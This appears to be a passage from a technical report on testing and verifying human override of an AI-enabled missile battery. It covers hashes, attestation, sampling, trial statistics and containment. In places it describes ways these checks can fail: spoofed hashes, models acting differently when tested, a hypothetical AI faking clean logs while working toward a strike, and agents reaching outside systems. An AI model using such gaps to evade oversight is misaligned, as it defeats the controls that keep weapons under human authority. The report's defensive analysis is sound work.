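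| Code and weights | The program, and the numbers that a trained model uses to turn inputs into outputs | Conventional code in the abort path accepts a valid cancel order in every state the analysts examined | A distracted operator, a jammed link or a stuck relay |

Observers need little access to check the main override claim. If they know when the test team introduced the error, they can time the battery's response from outside. But they cannot see how close the battery came to failing, because a launcher that blocked the shot with a tenth of a second to spare looks the same as one that blocked it eight seconds early.

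Observers can use logs to locate a fault, but the system under test usually writes them. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays perfect authentication records while the model inside it ignores an ally's confirmation and works towards a strike. The case is hypothetical, but ordinary faults can also corrupt a log. A launcher with a slow clock might record that it fired before the cancel order when it fired afterwards. The observer can catch this by checking the log against an independent clock or a probe on the firing circuit.

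Observers need the deepest access to check the claim that the battery has no dangerous automation. A trial without an unauthorised launch shows only that none happened during those hours. An analyst who has the code can look for ways the software could switch itself to automatic mode or ignore an expired approval. For a small conventional program, the analyst can sometimes prove that there are none.

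Model weights are much less informative to read. An analyst can run the model on thousands of extra inputs but cannot read through millions of numbers and conclude that the model will never misclassify a friendly aircraft. This is another reason to keep the abort path separate from the AI, because the evaluator can then check the abort code without understanding the model. The evaluator still has to confirm that the two are separate by examining the wiring and code that connect them.

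### Is the tested system the one in the field?

Even an observer with full access examines only the unit that the air force supplied. A manufacturer could prepare that launcher with special care, or install an update after the inspectors leave. The tested unit can often differ from those the forces receive without anyone cheating. The general instruction on operational testing requires only that the tested system be "representative" of what the forces will receive, which allows small differences, and a small difference in software can matter a great deal.

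Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers must consider that retraining an AI model on the same data may produce a different model. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to fit the computer it will run on. A laboratory test of the original model therefore does not automatically cover the compressed version in the launcher.

The simplest precaution is to seal the tested configuration. The observers put tamper-evident seals on the launcher's computer, or lock a copy of its software in a safe that opens only with a key from each side. Later they can compare the software in fielded units with that copy. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the case, but not what they did. A sealed computer is also hard to repair or update, so it works better as a reference than as part of a weapon in daily use.

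A cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, makes the comparison quicker. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly produce a completely different string, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct another file that produces the same one. The observers record the hash of version 4.2 at the trial and calculate it again on a fielded launcher, without needing to read the code. If a dispute arises years later, the owner can let an agreed expert inspect the stored file and confirm that it matches the recorded hash.

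The hash covers only the data used to calculate it. If the observers leave out the settings file, somebody can lengthen the delay on the cancel control without changing the hash. The hash also cannot detect a worn relay or a badly trained operator. It matters who calculates the hash too, because an altered launcher that reports its own can repeat the old one.

Hardware attestation is meant to prevent that. A security chip in the launcher measures the software as it starts and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed result, so the launcher cannot replay an earlier one. But the inspector has to trust whoever made and installed the chip. A rival would not trust a chip from the owner's factory, and the owner would not want one supplied by a rival inside a missile launcher. Many chips also check the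 software only at start-up, so they can miss a change made while it is running.

Random selection deals with the specially prepared unit. The inspectors choose launchers from the operational stock at the last moment, so the owner has to keep all of them in good order. The protection depends on the size of the sample. Suppose that 10 of 100 launchers contain altered software. If the inspectors pick 10 at random, they have about a 1 in 3 chance of missing every altered one:

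(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

They would have to pick 25 to reduce that chance below 5%. An air force may refuse to take a quarter of its launchers out of service, especially in a crisis. Random selection also covers only the launchers the owner has declared, and it helps only if the inspectors can recognise an altered one.

These methods work better together. The inspectors could choose launchers at random, calculate the hashes with their own equipment, run the trials on those launchers and seal one as a reference. But a state can update the software on every launcher overnight, whereas rebuilding a fleet of missiles takes months or years. Inspectors would need the right to return after each update or a way to detect updates remotely.

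### Measuring a secret object

Nuclear inspectors have already had to examine objects whose owners would not let them look inside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads emit neutrons, so inspectors could measure the neutrons outside a missile and tell which type it was without opening it or learning how the warheads worked.

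A more detailed measurement reveals more about a weapon. The energies of the gamma rays from a warhead reveal facts about its materials and design, so an owner would not let a foreign inspector read them directly. Engineers responded with the information barrier, a closed device that takes the sensitive measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and shows only a green or red light. The criterion may be a property, such as the presence of plutonium of a certain quality, or a match with the recorded measurement of a reference warhead. If it is a match, the inspectors first need to be sure that the reference warhead is real.

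The owner and the inspector both have to trust the measuring device. The owner fears that it will secretly store the measurement, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a green light. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway developed a prototype together so that both could understand its parts. Another precaution is to build several identical devices, use one chosen at random and let the inspectors take another apart.

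### Does AI have a comparable signal?

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI systems "lack analogous verification methods" that could detect harmful outcomes before they occur. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

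They are right about a model's general tendencies, since no instrument can establish that a model will never recommend a disastrous strike, a risk they illustrate with simulations in which language models escalated conflicts. But this is a stricter standard than the INF inspectors applied to missiles. The inspectors used neutron counts to identify a missile's type, not to predict whether Moscow would launch it.

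A witnessed override is the kind of physical event they want. An operator orders the battery to stop at a certain moment, the voltage in the firing circuit drops, and the missile stays on the launcher. Two observers who distrust each other can measure this with their own instruments and should get the same answer, regardless of how the software works. AI does therefore have a signal comparable to the neutrons for the narrow question of whether this battery stopped on this occasion.

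The battery's response to an override is a weaker signal than the neutron count, though. Plutonium emits neutrons all the time, whether or not an inspector is present, but the battery's response depends on its software, its crew and the jamming, and a model may act differently if it detects a test. Observers therefore have to infer the override's reliability from many trials, whereas the neutron count reflected a lasting property of the missile.

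The point at which the witnessed event begins also determines how much of the override chain the inspectors see. If an official tells the operator when to press cancel, they see only the machine's part and miss the operator's, which is the weakest. To witness the whole chain, the inspectors must be able to introduce an error without warning the crew.

A successful cancellation is no evidence that the battery won't fire without permission on another day. It also doesn't help if the operator believes a wrong recommendation and never tries to cancel. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI, because inspectors could measure it. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis for research. Even if the link holds, measuring computing power would not help with override, because a tiny conventional program can also ignore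 a cancel order.

Inspectors could borrow the information barrier more directly. A closed device could receive the time when the error first appeared and a reading from the firing circuit, then show a green light if the launcher held fire within 20 seconds. The inspectors would learn whether the battery met the limit, but not its exact response time or how its radar works. They would have to choose the scenarios, because otherwise the owner could pick easy ones. The owner would want to limit how often they could vary the jamming, because enough green and red lights would reveal the jamming strength at which the override starts to fail.

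## Calculating how many trials are needed

Even if the airfield battery holds fire in 20 trials out of 20, an observer still knows little about whether it meets its requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 100. A battery that fails 1 time in 10 would get through 20 trials without a failure about 12% of the time. The evaluator needs enough trials that a battery that fails 1 time in 100 would very probably fail at least once.

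Suppose that the override fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The override works once with probability 1 − p, and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the evaluator looks for the p at which an unbroken run of n successes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The run would be even less likely at any higher p, so the solution is the confidence bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with the results. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. After 300 successes in a row, the bound is about 1%.

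| Limit on failures | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The battery's claim therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. One failure wouldn't prove that the battery's failure rate is above the limit, because even a very good override fails occasionally. But the evaluator then has to add the probability that a bad battery would fail exactly once to the probability that it would never fail. This adds a second term, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the left side of the equation and raises the number of trials by nearly 60%, to 473. A second failure would raise it to 628.

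The evaluator has to decide before the first trial how many failures to allow. Consider a battery that fails 1 time in 1,000, ten times better than required. If the plan is 299 trials with no failures allowed, this battery will still be rejected about 26% of the time. With 473 trials and one failure allowed, the risk drops to 8%. The evaluator can't start with the shorter plan and switch to the longer one after seeing a failure, because that second chance would raise a bad battery's probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

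### Slow trials and fast ones

Trials with operators take a long time because the crew needs a period of ordinary air traffic before each error, so that they don't expect it, and the test team has to reset the equipment afterwards. If each trial takes 12 minutes, 299 trials take about 60 hours. The 2,995 trials needed for a limit of 0.1% take about 599 hours, or 15 working weeks.

A test rig that works the cancel switch and reads the voltage in the firing circuit might need only 2 seconds per trial. It could run 29,956 trials in under 17 hours, and the supplier could then truthfully report a failure probability below 0.01%.

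That figure would leave out the operator, who accounted for about 5 of the 6 failures per 100 in the worked example. The rig's results also can't reduce the number of operator trials needed. For the whole override to fail less than 1% of the time, the operators alone must fail less than 1% of the time, and showing that takes at least 299 trials.

The 17-hour rig test is still worth running. If the launcher fails to respond to 1 cancel signal in 5,000, the fault has only a 6% chance of appearing in 299 operator trials, but the rig would almost certainly find it.

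### When 3,000 trials are worth 275

The trials in the table are independent, but trials that repeat the same scenario usually aren't. An operator who spots a friendly aircraft in the return corridor once will probably spot it again when the same track is repeated. A hundred trials of one scenario provide much less information than a hundred trials of different scenarios.

The standard correction for this in survey statistics is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 3,000 trials then provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so the battery would narrowly miss its requirement after 600 hours of work.

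More repetitions would hardly help, because with 30 scenarios and this correlation, the runs can never be worth more than 300 independent trials. Spreading the same 3,000 runs across 300 scenarios, with 10 runs each, would be worth about 1,580.

The figure of 275 is approximate because the correction describes how correlation affects the uncertainty of an average and isn't exact for a run without failures. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because evaluators can't estimate how failures cluster if they haven't seen any.

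In the worst case, extra trials add no evidence about an override's reliability. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. At the extreme, a system either passes every trial in a series or fails every one. An override that fails 1 time in 10 would then have a 90% chance of passing every trial, whether the series had 30 trials or 3 million.

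Failures can cluster for several ordinary reasons. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that the software's internal state may stay corrupted after a first failure, or its surroundings may grow steadily more stressful, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Independence is more plausible when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings return to a fresh state between demands. The test team can therefore restart the software after each trial, change the crews and run the scenarios in random order.

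The scenarios also have to match real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) says that software that is reliable in one environment may be unreliable in another, and that there was then no method for converting a result from one to the other. An air force can estimate how often its aircraft return with broken transponders, but it can't estimate jamming the same way, because the enemy decides how much to use. If the evaluator wants a separate bound of 1% for each of four jamming levels, the 299 trials have to be repeated at each level, for a total of 1,196.

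### What testing alone cannot show

For the strictest requirements, the numbers become absurd. Littlewood and Strigini considered software for civil aircraft, where a common limit was one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what somebody with no other knowledge could conclude from a long test without failures. Under their assumptions, the chance of getting through a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

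t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running another thousand without failure. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would first need to observe a billion, which is more than 100,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached a similar result with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a 1-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and an estimate of the failure rate based on that one failure would still be very uncertain.

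Finding and fixing faults during testing makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults appear first, and the remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less.

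These arguments don't rule out the battery's claim, which is far more modest. But Saltini and Pan propose a limit for accidental nuclear launch of 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 30 million years without a failure. Between these extremes, what testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that people wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. By then, faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment worked and could tell a success from a failure.

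Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that fits part of an override. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days. The override switch is similar, since operators rarely need it and a rig can exercise it in seconds. Butler and Finelli warn that the tester must also check whether each response was correct, which often takes longer than the response. For the battery this is easy, because the firing circuit is either live or dead. The exception doesn't cover the operators, because testers can't speed them up.

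Engineers disagree about how to handle the rest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the safety standard discussed earlier, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether and rely on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that there is little hard evidence of how well such practices work, and that saying one practice gives more assurance than another is already a claim about probability.

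### Adding what is known beforehand

The zero-failure bound does not use anything the evaluator knew before the first trial, but Bayesian statistics can. The evaluator begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. If the prior treats every failure rate as equally plausible, 298 successes give 95% confidence that the battery fails less than 1% of the time. That is only one trial fewer than before, so reducing the number substantially requires a stronger prior.

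*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists the evidence that could justify one: long successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process and team. For the battery, such evidence might be years of records from an older launcher with the same abort circuit.

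Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian methods but doubted that they could close a large gap between the hours tested and the hours claimed. In their example, a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and somebody wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. That person must have believed before the test that the chance was already about 46%, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

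Few evaluators could defend a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the evaluator states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 75% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.1%". The evaluator then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the system among all those that fit this statement.

When no trial fails, Salako and Zhao show that the worst prior has a simple form. It puts all the favourable probability, θ, at the stated value ε, and the rest at the limit b that the system has to meet. After n successes, the confidence that the system meets the limit is

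θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For the battery, b is 1%. If ε is 0.1%, an evaluator who starts out 90% sure of that value needs 83 successful trials to reach 95% confidence. One who starts out 75% sure needs 204, and one who starts out 50% sure needs 326, which is more than the 299 of the classical test. An evaluator who starts out 95% sure needs no trials, so the evaluator's initial confidence deserves at least as much scrutiny as the trials.

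Using a prior is awkward when observers distrust each other. The air force may be 90% sure of its battery on the basis of files that a foreign inspector can't read, while the inspector may be 50% sure at best. They could watch the same 100 trials and disagree about whether the battery had passed. The zero-failure bound is the better basis for a joint verdict because they need to agree only on the trials. The air force can still use its own prior for internal decisions.

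Conservative assumptions can also increase the number of trials needed. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many demands a system must handle before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. If the assessor's starting belief, or prior, treats every failure rate as equally plausible, the system must handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor specifies only part of that prior, the conservative method requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on which of three partial versions is used. After one failure, the requirement rises to 9,229 with the full prior and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the partial versions. With some weaker priors, no number of later successes is enough once the system has failed.

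If an assessor doubts that trials are independent, further successes can eventually reduce confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao considered a hypothetical assessor with a 5% suspicion that successes tend to cluster. As successes accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. An unbroken run of successes may come from an excellent system, but it may also come from tests that are too easy or equipment that misses failures. On the most cautious reading, flawed testing eventually becomes the more likely explanation.

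In their other paper, Salako and Zhao found an exception for software simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the assessor is 70% sure that the software is faultless and keeps the 5% suspicion, confidence levels off at about 93% instead of collapsing. The battery's small abort program might be simple enough to qualify, but human operators are never faultless. For trials with operators, the test team can instead remove the suspicion by secretly disconnecting the cancel circuit in a few extra runs and checking that the instruments record a failure each time.

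### Updates and early stopping

An update can reset the count of successful trials to zero, because the 299 successes came from tests of the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this applies even when the only change is a repair, because there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

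After a system fails and is repaired, it is more conservative to keep the whole test record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start a new record. Salako and Muhammad explain that Littlewood and Wright showed this in 1997. A new record would leave out the failure that made the repair necessary. Keeping the old one prevents a supplier from repeatedly patching and retesting a system until it passes by luck.

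Updates also limit how strict a requirement can be. If the supplier releases a new version every month, the evaluator can finish the 60 hours of operator trials for a limit of 1% but not the 599 hours for 0.1%. To reuse results from the old version, the evaluator would need separate evidence that the new version is no worse. Salako and Zhao describe work since 2020 that extends the conservative method to such cases.

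The evaluator can save some of this time with a sequential plan, which sets rules in advance for stopping early. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. After each trial, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far if the battery is bad by their probability if it is good. If a bad battery fails once in 100 trials and a good one once in 1,000, each failure multiplies this ratio by 10 and each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The evaluator rejects the battery if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps the risk of rejecting a good battery and the risk of accepting a bad one at roughly 5% each.

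Under these rules, the battery passes after 326 trials without a failure, the same number as for the evaluator who began 50% sure, because both calculations compare the same two failure rates. One failure postpones acceptance to trial 581, and a second failure within the first 185 trials means rejection. A good battery needs roughly 400 trials on average, compared with 628 for a fixed-length plan with similar risks. The battery from the worked example, which fails about 6 times in 100, would usually be rejected after about 30 trials, or about 6 hours.

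The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how long the test will last, which makes it hard to book a firing range. The scenarios also have to come in random order, because if the easy ones came first, the battery could pass before it was tested on a difficult one.

### From a single demand to a year of service

To calculate the yearly risk, the evaluator combines the bound on the probability of failure per demand with the expected number of demands per year. If the bound is 0.1%, the yearly risk of a failed override is at most about 0.05% at the peacetime rate of one demand every two years, but could be as high as about 11% at the wartime rate of ten a month.

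The size of the fleet matters in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The rule of 3/n also works for dangerous automation, with n as the number of hours. If the battery never fires without authority during the 599 hours of operator trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it does so less than once every 200 hours, which is very weak assurance for a missile battery. To show that the rate is below once in ten years of continuous operation, one battery would have to run for 30 years without an unauthorised launch, or 20 batteries for a year and a half. Simulations that search for rare failures can find some unauthorised launches sooner, but their results can't be converted into a failure rate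 this simply.

### How US nuclear forces use a few live tests

The United States has long had to estimate the reliability of weapons it can rarely fire. Its methods are partly public because the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. Hayes (2026) examines the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

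For a new weapon, the armed services must run enough tests to estimate its reliability within a set margin, at a set level of confidence. Each year after that, they test only whether reliability has dropped by more than a certain amount since the year before. This takes fewer launches than a new estimate would, but it detects only large changes. The instruction's numbers are secret, so suppose a service fires four missiles a year. If their reliability had fallen from 90% to 70%, there would still be a 24% chance that all four would succeed.

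The services supplement the launches with other evidence. They may split a mission into phases and score each one separately, as an evaluator might split the override chain. Twice a year, Minuteman missile crews simulate a launch, including turning the keys, and stop just before the missile would fire. Results from laboratories and exercises can also count if the service states their source. A service that can't run enough tests has to request a waiver and estimate how large a decline it could still detect.

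Two of these rules would suit the battery well. The first is that the test weapons should, over time, form a random sample of the deployed force. The second is that the services record every result, with the reasons for failures and exclusions, so that a reader can repeat the calculation. Exclusions need particular attention in a small test. If the air force persuades the evaluator to disregard the only failure, the number of trials needed for the 1% limit falls from 473 to 299.

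The instruction requires the services to measure how often crews receive a valid launch order and complete every step in time, but that figure isn't part of the weapon reliability calculation. Hayes illustrates the effect with invented numbers. If the missile works 90% of the time and the crew does its part 85% of the time, the order leads to a working weapon only 76.5% of the time, while a planner who looks only at the missile would see 90%.

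Hayes concludes that such figures may give commanders false confidence. He draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, who argued that nobody could put a meaningful single probability on communications during a nuclear attack, because links would fail and recover from one minute to the next. The criticism is strongest for wartime communications, which no peacetime launch can reproduce, and weaker for the missile itself, whose engine and guidance work much the same in a test as in a war. The battery's override depends on both kinds of part, and a war would change its radio link and operators most.

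## Building the test environment and running the trials

To collect 299 successful overrides, the test team has to bring the airfield battery within seconds of firing at a friendly aircraft 299 times without hurting anyone. It also has to confirm that the operator's order stopped the launch each time, because a launcher can hold fire for other reasons.

The work has seven steps:

1. Fix the configuration, so that every trial tests the same system.
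2. Put instruments on each step of the override chain.
3. Rehearse containment, in case the battery doesn't stop.
4. Run baseline trials without faults or override commands.
5. Issue override commands at moments that the observers choose.
6. Inject faults, such as jamming or a frozen display.
7. Compare the battery's own logs with the observers' recordings.

If step 6 exposes a defect and the supplier changes the software, the team goes back to step 1.

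### Live, simulated and mixed trials

The team first has to decide how much of the test to run live and how much to simulate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes a mix of live, virtual and constructive testing. Live testing uses actual systems in real surroundings. Virtual testing uses simulated systems, often with a person at the controls, and constructive testing uses only models. The department advises teams to start mostly with models and add virtual and live testing as the system matures.

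A fully live trial of the battery would send a piloted aircraft with a dead transponder towards loaded missiles, and a failed override could kill the pilot. A pure simulation could run thousands of trials overnight, but it would leave out the radio link, sticking relays and crew fatigue.

A mixed trial avoids most of these problems. The crew, console, link and launcher are real, but a computer feeds simulated radar tracks to the classification software. The team replaces the missile's igniter with a dummy load, a device that absorbs the firing current, so a failed override produces a voltage reading instead of an explosion.

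The simulated track is the weak point because it may be cleaner than any track a real radar produces. The department lists the realism of simulations among the method's main limits. The team can check this realism by flying a real aircraft down the return corridor, with its transponder off and the dummy load connected, and then running a simulated copy of the flight. If the software and crew respond differently to the two, the simulated trials are probably too easy or too hard.

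The guidebook covers systems that act physically and excludes decision aids, so it doesn't cover a program that only recommends targets. Such a program is easier to test safely because the dangerous thing it can do is send a message. The team can run it in a copy of the headquarters network and check whether any recommendation goes out as an order without a human step.

### Preparing the battery and the range

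Fixing the configuration means freezing the classification model, the settings, the console layout, the radio's software and the crew's written procedures. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume, warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input and that developers change configurations quickly. Both make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

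Testers place instruments along the override chain. A probe on the cancel switch records the press, a receiver beside the launcher records when the signal arrives, and a probe on the firing circuit records when the voltage drops. A camera films the operator's screen to capture the confirmation. The operator's noticing and deciding leave no electrical trace, so these instruments can time them only together, from the first sign of the error to the press. The shortest steps in the invented timings for the battery take 0.2 seconds, so the clocks on all the instruments must agree to within about a hundredth of a second.

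The steps inside the software are harder to observe. The Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning built-in tools that record what the system perceived and how it reached a decision. With those records, testers can tell a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. But the department notes that monitoring a program while it runs usually slows it down. A delay of a tenth of a second could matter just before launch, so the team should repeat some trials with the recorders switched off and compare the times.

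Testers need containment measures in case the battery doesn't stop. The department notes in its safety advice that they may have to run an autonomous system before anyone fully understands its risks. They also lose the protection of an operator in continuous control. The department recommends emergency stop buttons, interlocks and manual takeover controls for disengaging a system under test. It also recommends a deterministic "wrapper", a type of run-time monitor, that can take control and bring the system to a fail-safe condition.

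This emergency stop has to be separate from the override under test. If both use the same radio, jamming will disable them together. If the wrapper stops the system before the operator's order takes effect, the team will record a stop that the override didn't cause. The team should log every intervention and count it as a failed override if the battery was about to fire. The dummy load makes this simpler for the battery, because the team can let the firing sequence finish when an override fails, but a moving vehicle needs the wrapper.

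Neither the guidebook nor the department's manual on testing AI gives a pass mark for disengagement. The department acknowledges that its ethical principles for AI, including "governable", have "no clear and established standards for implementation, testing, or evaluation" in autonomous systems.

A US Navy accident shows why the rehearsal should begin before the first trial. On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour for a test, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy off. One drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on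 the drone's autonomy mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, including the boat towing it.

The captain could not take control of the drone. Another towboat moved between him and the advancing drone, and a third pulled him out. The drones later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their operating mode. The test plan had treated the tow as transport to the test, but people were already at risk during it. An emergency stop should be within reach of whoever is closest to the machine, and a lock that a remote message can open needs a physical barrier as a backup.

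Containment also has to cover a system that leaves the test area. After operators lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan, a crewed American fighter had to shoot it down before it crossed the border, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed. The battery's test network should therefore have no cable or radio path to a live launcher, a command network or the internet. Before the trials, somebody on the team should check this by trying to send a message out of the network.

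### Did the command cause the stop?

The baseline trials show what the battery does when nobody intervenes. Suppose the crew doesn't use the cancel control in 100 trials with a misclassified friendly aircraft, and the launcher holds fire in 40 of them. Perhaps the aircraft turned to land and the software corrected its own mistake. In those 40 trials, an override command would have appeared to work even if it had no effect.

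The evaluator can use matched runs to measure how often the override fails when it is needed. The team runs each scenario twice with the same track, jamming and operator inputs, once with the cancel command and once without it. Suppose the launcher holds fire in 97 of 100 runs with the command and 40 of 100 without it. Only about 60 of the runs with the command needed an override, and the launcher still fired in 3 of them, so the failure rate on demand is about 3 in 60, or 5%. A supplier could advertise a 97% success rate by counting all 100 runs. The 5% figure assumes that the command never makes a launch more likely.

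Matched runs also affect how many trials the team needs. If only 60% of the trials need an override, 299 successes include only about 179 real demands. The confidence bound is then 1.7%, above the battery's limit of 1%. The team would need about 500 trials to get 299 real demands. It could avoid most of the extra trials by using the baseline trials to find scenarios in which the battery nearly always fires unless somebody stops it.

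A second control is to have the observers set the timing. If the supplier knows when the order will come, its engineers can program the launcher to stop at that time, or the crew can wait, ready to cancel. In trials with a crew, the observers should choose when the error appears and give no warning. In trials of the machine alone, they should choose when to send the cancel signal.

Observers who distrust each other can jointly choose when to send the abort signal. For each trial, each side seals a number from 0 to 179 in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers, and subtract 180 if the total is 180 or more. The result is the delay, in tenths of a second, between the first sign of the error and the signal, so it ranges from 0 to 17.9 seconds. If either side picked its number at random, the other can neither predict nor steer the result. Even the latest signal leaves the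 machine its usual 1.5 seconds before launch. Only about 1 trial in 18 will fall in the final second of the range, where software is most likely to reject an abort, so the team should run extra trials there and report them separately.

Testing the claim that the battery has no dangerous automation requires a third control, a real opportunity for the battery to fire without approval. A battery with its firing circuit switched off will never fire without approval, and neither will one that never detects a target. The evaluator can check that the opportunity was real by changing one condition and confirming that the battery then fires into the dummy load.

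| Forbidden act | Opportunity in the trial | Proof that the opportunity was real |
|---|---|---|
| Firing without approval | A hostile track is in range, the circuit is live and nobody approves the shot | The battery fires on the same track when the crew approves |
| Resuming after a stop | A new hostile track appears after the crew has stopped all firing | The battery fires on that track when nobody has ordered a stop |
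| Firing on an expired approval | The target disappears and returns just after the approval expires | The battery fires when the target returns just before the approval expires |
| Firing outside the set area | A hostile track passes just outside the boundary | The battery fires when the same track passes just inside |

In 2023, engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida programmed a small uncrewed aircraft with a flight path that crossed the edge of its permitted airspace, then handed control to the onboard autonomy. Each time the aircraft approached the boundary, a watchdog program disengaged the autonomy and sent the aircraft back to a set point, according to Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* The team made five flights totaling 2.7 hours.

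The programmed path would have taken the aircraft over the boundary, but the watchdog made it turn back. Although Sandboxx concluded that the aircraft's AI "made the right decision", the flights are evidence about the watchdog and don't show what the autonomy would do without it. The same software can also change the surroundings that the autonomy perceives, so a team can simulate an opportunity for it to do something dangerous without creating a real hazard.

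### The unused switch on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used to test AI pilots in real flight. The Department of Defense lists it among its surrogate platforms, well-understood vehicles that stand in for the ones the software will eventually control. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with controls that could disable the AI. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the pilots hadn't needed to use these controls during the dogfights.

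The dogfights are encouraging evidence of how well the AI flies, but they don't show that the switch works, because the pilots never needed to use it. If the pilots took back control at the end of each exercise, those handovers would count as tests of the switch, provided somebody recorded them.

The record is also limited evidence about the AI. Even if no pilot had needed to intervene on any of the 21 flights, the upper confidence bound on the chance of needing to intervene would be about 13% per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so they didn't test one fixed system. And a safety pilot who overlooked a dangerous manoeuvre, or decided to tolerate it, would leave the same record as one who had nothing to correct.

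A better test of the switch would have the safety pilot disengage the AI at random moments, including when it was flying well. The results would apply only to aircraft with someone aboard, because an uncrewed aircraft has to receive the order over a radio link.

### Injecting faults

In fault injection, the team breaks or degrades one part of a system to see how the whole responds. The Department of Defense recommends testing invalid inputs, slow networks, crashes and race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. It advises teams to automate these tests where they can and repeat them after every code change.

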